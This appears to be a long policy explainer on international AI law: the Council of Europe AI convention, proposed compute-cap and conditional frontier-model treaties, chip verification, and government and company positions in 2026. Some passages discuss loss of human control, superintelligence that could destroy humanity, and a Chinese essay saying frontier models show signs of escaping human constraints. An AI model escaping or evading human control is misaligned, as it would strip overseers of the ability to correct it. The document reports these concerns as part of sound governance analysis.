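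When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies through the AI Act. Norway has also promised to apply these chapters to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025 but named none. According to the Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025), Ukraine's digital ministry presented the treaty as a set of principles for the public sector. No other signatory has made a declaration yet.

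The choice matters to the woman who was refused a loan. The EU's AI Act classifies credit-scoring software as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, the developer will have to test and document the software, and she will be able to ask the bank for an explanation. If she lived in Ukraine, the government could rely on a voluntary code for banks, although she might still have rights under other Ukrainian laws. Stoyanova finds the legal difference between the two options hard to pin down because governments have wide discretion under both. But in practice, the EU has committed itself to using a specific law, while Ukraine has left its method open.

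Under the EU's legal basis for joining, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the Union is to implement the convention exclusively through EU law. Ratification therefore created no separate duties for companies in the EU. If the EU later weakened the AI Act, the convention's principles would still bind it, but they are probably too general to prevent most changes.

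### Principles, remedies and risk management

The convention's principles cover human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. For most of them, a party must "adopt or maintain" measures, so its existing laws can meet the requirement if they are good enough. The duties vary in strength. Parties must have measures to protect privacy, but need only promote reliability "as appropriate". On innovation, the convention only encourages them to set up supervised environments where companies can test new systems.

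The convention requires governments to apply the human rights they already recognise to decisions that involve AI. The convention creates no new rights, as its explanatory report makes clear. Applying existing rights can still help people who do not know that software contributed to a decision or cannot find out how the software worked.

In the case of the woman refused housing benefit, Article 14 requires her government to make sure that the city documents the system and gives the records to the bodies authorised to see them. She must be able to complain to a competent authority and, where appropriate, receive enough information to contest the decision. These duties apply only to systems that can "significantly affect human rights", and each party decides which systems do. The overall duty to provide remedies is also limited to those that a party's other international obligations already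 require.

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI. These measures must take account of the severity and likelihood of harm, include monitoring and documentation, and continue throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use and after significant changes. Each party must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention leaves that judgement to each party and does not itself ban any use of AI.

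The AI Act sorts many AI systems into risk categories with fixed duties, whereas the convention leaves such classifications to governments. Stoyanova argues that this does not necessarily weaken the convention's obligations, because parties must also comply with human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgments could make the AI convention's principles more precise. A vague treaty could plausibly gain force this way among Council of Europe members, but not in the United States, Canada or Japan, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

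### Security, defence and research

Article 3 also limits the convention's reach in three areas:

- **National security.** Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. A system with both security and civilian uses also remains covered for its civilian uses.
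- **National defence.** The convention excludes defence completely. This was probably not a concession to any particular government, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already places defence outside the organisation's remit.
- **Research and development.** The convention does not apply to work on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer makes a system available, its earlier design and development must in principle comply too.

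The security exclusion gives governments the most room for abuse. The convention does not define national security interests or empower an outside body to review a government's claim to be protecting them. A government could, for example, describe the surveillance of protesters as a security matter. Citizens could still challenge the surveillance under other human rights treaties, but they could not rely on the AI convention's requirements for documentation and risk assessment.

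### Reporting and supervision

Representatives of the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. Each government must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public authorities and private companies. The conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes, but its recommendations are not binding. Each party must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

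The convention has no penalties for governments that break it. Lawyers at Bird & Bird considered its compliance mechanism vague, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. A party can also leave on three months' notice, compared with a year for the bribery convention.

But a treaty's supervision can become stricter than its text suggests. The working group on the bribery convention built its demanding peer reviews from a short article, and the AI conference could try to do the same. However, it must agree on its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single party could block a strict review. The parties also have less reason to watch each other closely than competing exporters did, since a government may lose little if another country's welfare office uses a biased system.

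### What a frontier AI company would have to do

Like the bribery convention, the AI convention reaches companies only through governments. A developer of frontier models would face new rules only if a government adopted them in order to comply, or if a public authority wrote them into a contract. The effect would depend on what the company does and where:

| Company's activity | What the convention could add |
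|---|---|
| Supplying a model to a public authority | Contract terms on documentation, testing and help for people who challenge decisions |
| Selling to private customers in the EU | Nothing beyond EU law |
| Selling to private customers in a party that applies Chapters II to VI but has no AI law | New national rules, probably on risk assessment, documentation and testing |
| Selling to private customers in a party that chose other measures | Possibly only a voluntary code |
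| Developing a model that is not yet available for use | Usually nothing |
| Working on national defence | Nothing |

The convention is less specific than the AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The convention does not limit the computing power or abilities of a model, require a licence before training or provide for international inspections. Its risk assessments could cover a model that helps someone carry out a mass attack, since such an attack would violate the right to life, but the text does not mention such dangers.

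It is also unclear how the research exclusion would apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because the convention does not define "made available for use". A company could argue that the phrase refers to outside customers, while a government could reply that employees are users too. If the company's reading prevailed, the convention might not cover a powerful model that wrote the company's software or carried out its research.

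Switzerland may be the first test of whether the convention leads to new rules. It has no general AI law, and its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Swiss communications office OFCOM, officials are drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. They are also preparing industry standards and voluntary commitments, and have published a guide for companies and associations writing their own AI codes. Frontier developers could face some new duties in Switzerland, but the balance between law and voluntary measures is not yet settled.

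The Council of Europe has also approached companies directly. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). Such an agreement may be useful, but it depends on the company being willing to take part.

### Ratifications still needed

The EU became the first party to ratify on 15 May 2026, two months after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, and no other government appears to have ratified since.

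Fifteen Council of Europe member states, the EU and five non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) have signed the convention. The other six non-members that joined the talks have not signed, and no EU country has signed individually. According to a Council of Europe leaflet, the signatories include all members of the G7 group of large advanced economies, but this is true only if France, Germany and Italy are counted as signatories through the EU.

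The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states. Ratifications by the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel would not be enough, because none is a member state.

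If EU countries continue to act only through the EU, the three Council of Europe members that must ratify the treaty for it to take effect will have to come from the 19 outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. The threshold is low, and small states such as Andorra or San Marino count as much as the United Kingdom. Switzerland is unlikely to ratify soon because it does not plan to consult the public on its draft law until spring 2027. Ukraine's parliament must still approve the treaty.

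Three months must pass after the fifth qualifying ratification, and the convention then takes effect on the first day of the following month. Even if the missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in November 2025, when no signatory had ratified it.

This pace is not unusual. The Council of Europe's data protection convention opened for signature in January 1981 and entered into force in 1985. All 46 current member states and nine others have since ratified it. But delay matters more for AI because the technology changes quickly, and governments wrote the AI convention for the systems they knew in 2024.

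### Wide membership or strong duties

Campaigners objected most strongly to the convention's treatment of companies and national security. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, an open letter signed by groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. A widely endorsed letter quoted by the Global Governance Institute warned that the weakened treaty would offer "little meaningful protection" to individuals.

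Some of the criticism came from official bodies. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Before the last round of talks, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, publicly criticised the draft as too general. It had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation.

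Tech Policy Press' *Time for an International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* accuses the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan of inconsistency because in 2019 they endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which made no distinction between public and private systems. The criticism is fair as far as the principles go, but they are not legally binding.

The case for a flexible treaty was that more states would join it. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's secretary general, presented the convention as a legal standard for states on different continents that share the same values, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*. Her successor, Alain Berset, argues that without agreed rules, people accountable to nobody will control AI. The explanatory report also cites wide membership to justify letting federal states limit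 their obligations where their regional governments hold the relevant powers. The United States could use that provision and choose "other appropriate measures" for companies. The convention would then bind it mainly in how federal agencies use AI.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) thinks that the convention's flexible, technology-neutral principles make it more robust, but that its exemptions for national security and most private activity will probably limit its effectiveness.

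So far, the governments that demanded the concession on companies have signed the convention but not ratified it. The United States also won changes to the tobacco convention, then signed but never ratified it. US ratification is still possible, since the United States joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2006, five years after it opened for signature. But that treaty mainly helped police forces work together, which the Senate is more likely to approve than human rights duties.

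The negotiators' argument for including the United States is also weaker for AI than it was for bribery. A government can regulate any company that sells AI to its residents, wherever it is based, as the EU does through the AI Act. European governments could therefore have agreed, without American consent, on strict rules for credit-scoring software that also covered American suppliers selling in Europe. They would have needed the United States mainly to control how American companies develop and test models before release, and the convention excludes most of that work.

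A stricter treaty might still have attracted few countries beyond those that already follow EU rules. The United Kingdom opposed one, and smaller states may have hesitated to impose duties on companies that could withdraw their products. The compromise also allows any party to go further than the convention requires. It mainly disadvantages people in countries that would have ratified a treaty with firm duties for companies but will now choose the weaker option. The number of these countries will become clearer as more governments ratify and have to declare their choice.

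## Proposed treaties on computing power and frontier AI models

The Council of Europe convention excludes most of companies' work on AI models before release, and it sets no limit on how powerful the models may be. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties that would apply earlier in development, starting with the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Most of the drafts regulate training through the computing power, or compute, it uses. Chips supply this compute, and governments can track them more easily than software because they are physical goods that a few companies make.

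### A ban above a fixed limit

The strictest detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each party would promise not to develop it and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so.

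Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits cautiously. Developers could train a model with up to 10²² arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, as would using more than 10²³ operations to improve an existing model.

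By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would therefore forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below the largest size already reached.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other states would join the agreement later. A technical body would track chips and monitor training, subject to a veto by either council member. The parties would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the 2025 limits and would give a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. The council could then demand extra monitoring, call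 for sanctions or make the government give up hardware. As a last resort, states could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

This draft is illustrative and not ready for signature. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, described its authors as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. Miotti and Wasil had drafted a shorter moratorium in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

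### Trade, tests and protocols

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed another design, which relied on trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met international safety standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The paper gave the example of licences for training runs above 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The proposal did not cover military AI.

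If a country fails to get a certificate because its regulator never checks what developers do, certified countries could ban products made with its AI and refuse to sell it advanced chips. Similarly, the United States can already bar a country's airlines if that country's aviation oversight falls short of international standards.

Trager and colleagues also considered making these trade bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk losing its own certificate. This would counter the leakage that researchers found under the bribery convention, because outsiders would lose markets instead of gaining them. They cite 2022 research led by Steven Hoffman, who also led the 2019 study of the tobacco convention. It found that treaties linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. But software is harder to stop at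 a border than an aircraft, and the scheme could collapse if a major market left.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let development continue unless tests found an unacceptable risk. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that the idea builds on "if-then commitments", which the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had recommended with others. Governments' AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it during development. If an institute judged the risk of misuse or loss of human control unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

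Other researchers prefer a framework convention, the form governments chose for tobacco. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends one with a wide scope but specific duties on issues where states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, it also recommends listing the later protocols in the original text, with dates for negotiating them, to keep the convention from remaining vague. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, suggests nine possible protocols. Under its plan, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate controls existed.

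In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* again proposed a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate. A framework is easier to join because it leaves the hardest decisions for later, but states can then avoid those decisions. Most parties to the tobacco convention, for example, have not joined its protocol on smuggling. A protocol on frontier models would achieve little if the United States and China did not join it.

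| Design | Main duty | Members | Threshold | Supervision | Penalty or incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban (2025) | Stop large training runs and some research | United States and China, then all states | 10²² for monitoring, 10²⁴ for prohibition | US–Chinese council and technical body | Sanctions, loss of hardware, force as a last resort |
| Certification (2023) | License developers and data centres | Open to all, perhaps starting with a few | 10²⁴, as an example | National regulators, certified internationally | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
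| Conditional treaty (2025) | Test large models and pause the dangerous ones | At least the United States and China | Left to safety institutes | Safety institutes | No fixed penalty; each state enforces |
| Framework convention (2024) | General duties, with details in protocols | As many states as possible | Levels of risk | Bodies created by the convention | Market access and shared benefits |

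### How a compute threshold works

Suppose a company plans a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which MIRI's draft uses as a yardstick. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so this example assumes they reach 40 per cent of full speed. Together they perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 4 × 10¹⁸, operations a second, and the run takes 25 million seconds, about 289 days. With 100,000 chips it takes about 29 days.

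The threshold counts total operations, so the two runs count equally even though one is ten times faster. The same 10,000 chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three days, which is why the draft requires inspectors to approve a run before it begins. The draft limits groups of chips outside monitored facilities to 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

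Some governments have already used compute thresholds to regulate AI. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that, of the twenty, only the EU and South Korea used a numerical threshold. Most of the others relied on written descriptions of the covered models. A treaty could therefore build on some existing law, though there is no common international practice.

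Researchers also disagree widely about where to set a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. Four set an outright limit, and the highest, 10²⁷ operations, is a thousand times the lowest. The limits differ partly because their aims differ. A government that wants to stop only the next generation of models can choose a much higher limit than one that wants a wide safety margin.

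Any fixed limit on training operations would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, and 10,000 chips could train it in under four days instead of 289. A company that stayed just below an unchanged limit of 10²⁶ could by then build a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁷ operations today.

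Efficiency can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports an argument that efficient, freely available models have already made the EU's threshold "structurally obsolete". A threshold low enough to catch small dangerous models would also catch much harmless academic and business work.

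Most proposals therefore provide for regular revision. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could let the old limits return by withholding approval. The ban on research into efficient training is meant to slow the erosion of the limits, but it would be difficult to enforce because a few people can begin work on a new method with a small experiment.

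### What capability tests would add

A compute threshold is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing has to come during or after training, when a developer may already have a dangerous model, so governments would have to control the model's use as well as its creation.

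Under the conditional treaty, tests would mainly separate safe large models from dangerous ones. A company could train beyond the threshold as long as its model passed, so society would give up fewer benefits than under a fixed ban. The tests would be less effective against dangerous small models, because they would apply only to models above the threshold. Safety institutes could add other criteria to the threshold, but they would first need a way to find the small models.

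Tests of what a model might do in the wrong hands are also unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions probably cannot help someone build a biological weapon, but one that answers them well cannot necessarily do so either. To persuade policymakers, Righetti suggests trials such as giving a randomly chosen half of a group of non-experts help from a model and comparing what the two halves achieve.

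Such a trial would cost far more than an automated test and could delay a release by months. Testers would also need access to a model's internal workings, which companies guard closely, and public institutes would have to employ experts with security clearances. Miotti and Wasil would shift some of the burden to developers by making them prove that a model is safe, as companies in other dangerous industries must. They concede that developers do not yet understand their models well enough to prove this fully.

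The hardest issue for a treaty is who decides whether a model is too risky. If the American institute tested American models and its Chinese counterpart tested Chinese ones, each government would have to trust results it could not fully check and accept the other's view of what risk is acceptable. A training-compute threshold such as 10²⁵ operations is crude, but it leaves governments less to argue about.

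### Checking compliance

Governments enforcing a bribery treaty must detect payments that companies can easily hide. A treaty on computing power would cover large training runs, which need thousands of chips, a building, cooling equipment and a constant supply of power. Inspectors can look for these before a violation takes place.

An AI treaty would also have to meet a much higher standard than the bribery convention, which can be worthwhile even if many bribes go undetected. A treaty meant to prevent even one catastrophic system could fail because of one hidden data centre. Verifying compliance would also require knowing how the chips are used, not just where they are, because the same data centre could legally run an existing chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

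Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones and checking how their owners use them. Barten also co-wrote the conditional treaty, but the study openly discusses where such treaties could fail.

Tracking new AI chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it left.

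MIRI's draft would require each government, within 120 days, to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, into declared facilities and enter each chip's type, location and serial number in a register. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that an owner could not report working chips as scrap. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, and owners of smaller groups of chips could use them remotely after the move.

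Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding existing chips the weakest part of verification. They cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had linked only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings, but it was looking only for large sites, and governments could find out more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

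Whether an outsider can find a site depends mostly on its size. The following table combines their findings with the speeds from the earlier example:

| Chips at the site | Power use | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 289 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
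| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 289 days | 79 years | Little, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

Satellites can usually find the largest of these sites. One program that searches satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is only one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a deliberately hidden site may be harder to find than the table suggests, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency miners also draw large, steady amounts of power.

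Small hidden sites are a much bigger problem for a low threshold than for a high one. A secret site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's limit in a month but would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's low limit gives a wide safety margin if everyone complies, but is the hardest to police. A higher limit would be easier to enforce at first, but would become harder to enforce each year as algorithms improved.

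Insiders may report violations that satellites miss. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers, give them confidential ways to report and let inspectors interview researchers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that, by their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. But a small site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

**Checking how owners use their chips.** Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can watch the site with tamper-proof cameras and measure its power use and network traffic. They can also ask for the records of a declared training run, repeat part of the run and see whether the results match. If the parties still disagree, the owner can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect these checks to remain manageable even if thresholds fall, though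 they would be more expensive with more sites.

Only some of these methods are ready. Governments already have satellites, customs records and trained inspectors, and cloud companies could check their customers much as banks do. Methods that would let a company prove what it had trained without revealing its secrets need more research. So do controls built into the chips, which could report or block certain uses and reduce the need for inspectors. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that controls secure against a hostile government would take another two to five years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that most of the hardware methods best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that those available now would be of limited use.

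The drafters borrow many of their procedures from arms control. Under the START I treaty of 1991, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another country, and the United States passed a law in 1998 requiring its chemical companies to comply. These examples show that governments sometimes accept foreign inspectors, even in private industry.

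Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows that a measure is possible, not that it will work for AI. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. According to Trager and colleagues, the established nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI powers want to get ahead of each other.

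### Objections and replies

**Developers could evade a compute treaty by spreading training across many small sites.** To counter this, MIRI's draft treats chips with fast connections as one group even if they are in different buildings, limits how much memory an unmonitored group can have, and restricts research into distributed training. These rules would slow evasion, but better methods could let developers train over slower connections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary consumer chips out of their analysis, and Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers or would be right to try. If frontier training became possible on such machines, a compute treaty would no longer work.

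**Inspections could spread the technology they are supposed to control.** An inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how to build a better model. Some countries are thought to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to each country's own regulator, and foreigners would check only the regulator. This protects secrets, but rival countries would have to trust a regulator with an interest in protecting its own industry. MIRI's draft would let foreign inspectors see code and data on site, but would require logs of what they read and bar them from taking data away. Inspectors could still remember useful ideas.

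The treaty could concentrate power because governments would control access to large amounts of compute, track researchers and keep test results secret by default. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they argue that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people in a private company could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is strong for readers who expect superintelligence soon but much weaker for others, because the treaty would certainly give governments new powers, while the danger is speculative.

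How to share power between states also remains unsettled. Only the United States and China would start with seats on the Executive Council that MIRI proposes, although the limits would apply to everyone. Since the council would decide by consensus, either country could probably block a finding against itself. The OECD avoided this problem in its bribery reviews with a "consensus minus one" rule, which prevents the country under review from blocking a finding. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats for the leading AI countries, as the IAEA does for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and keeping other seats for the rest.

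**Society would lose the benefits of better AI.** Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh the loss. Their draft would let people continue to use existing models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But a restriction that might last for decades would also delay uses that nobody has yet thought of. The conditional treaty would preserve more of these benefits if its tests worked, but would offer less protection if they did not.

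The burden of these limits depends heavily on how long they last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified when the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the limit. A fixed end date would reassure governments that they were not giving up AI for good, but companies could spend the period preparing for a rush when it expired.

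Governments would also want a way to leave early. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the other parties could make sure the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so that a party could respond if an outsider began catching up. A year gives the remaining parties more protection, but a government that felt threatened might break the agreement in secret instead of waiting.

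## Where governments and AI companies stand on binding limits

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to negotiate a treaty limiting frontier AI. Britain wants an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, but apparently a political agreement rather than a legally binding one. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, want some limits on their own industry, but they have mostly asked for national laws and coordination between companies and have not called for a binding treaty between states.

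### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

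- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and people who would misuse it cannot get hold of it.

As Burnham has described it, the compact would not legally bind anyone. His office has not called it a treaty or mentioned ratification or penalties. The G20 has no founding treaty and cannot make law, and its leaders usually issue declarations, which are political promises. The four aims also set no limit on AI models' capabilities.

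Burnham acted after a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. It plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. These standards could matter more than a declaration, because any government could write them into its own law without waiting for other governments.

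*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. But Britain has no general AI law. A parliamentary committee asked for one in September, and *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles first. Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept standards it does not yet impose on developers such as London-based Google DeepMind.

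### The United States and China

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

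When Trump announced the accord, he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The administration accepts safety commitments that American companies make voluntarily at home, but it has shown no interest in an international body that could enforce them.

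China's public statements on AI have become more alarmed. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

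China's official proposals are much milder than the essay. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, but also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, along with an action plan that combined safety testing with help for poorer countries. Neither proposal included a cap on training or foreign inspections of data centres. China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up domestic AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

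### The EU and the United Nations

The EU already has binding rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and has ratified the Council of Europe convention, but its policy does not include a treaty that caps frontier models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned apps that create fake nude images. The EU seems more willing to forbid particular uses of AI than to limit how capable models become.

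In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a discussion forum for governments, companies and others. Its first two meetings are scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

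A scientific panel can still help lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, two years before governments adopted the climate convention. But scientists could already measure the danger that panel described, while AI researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day of Burnham's statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for continued work on smarter AI but want people to keep control of it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the limits would work. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could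 loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

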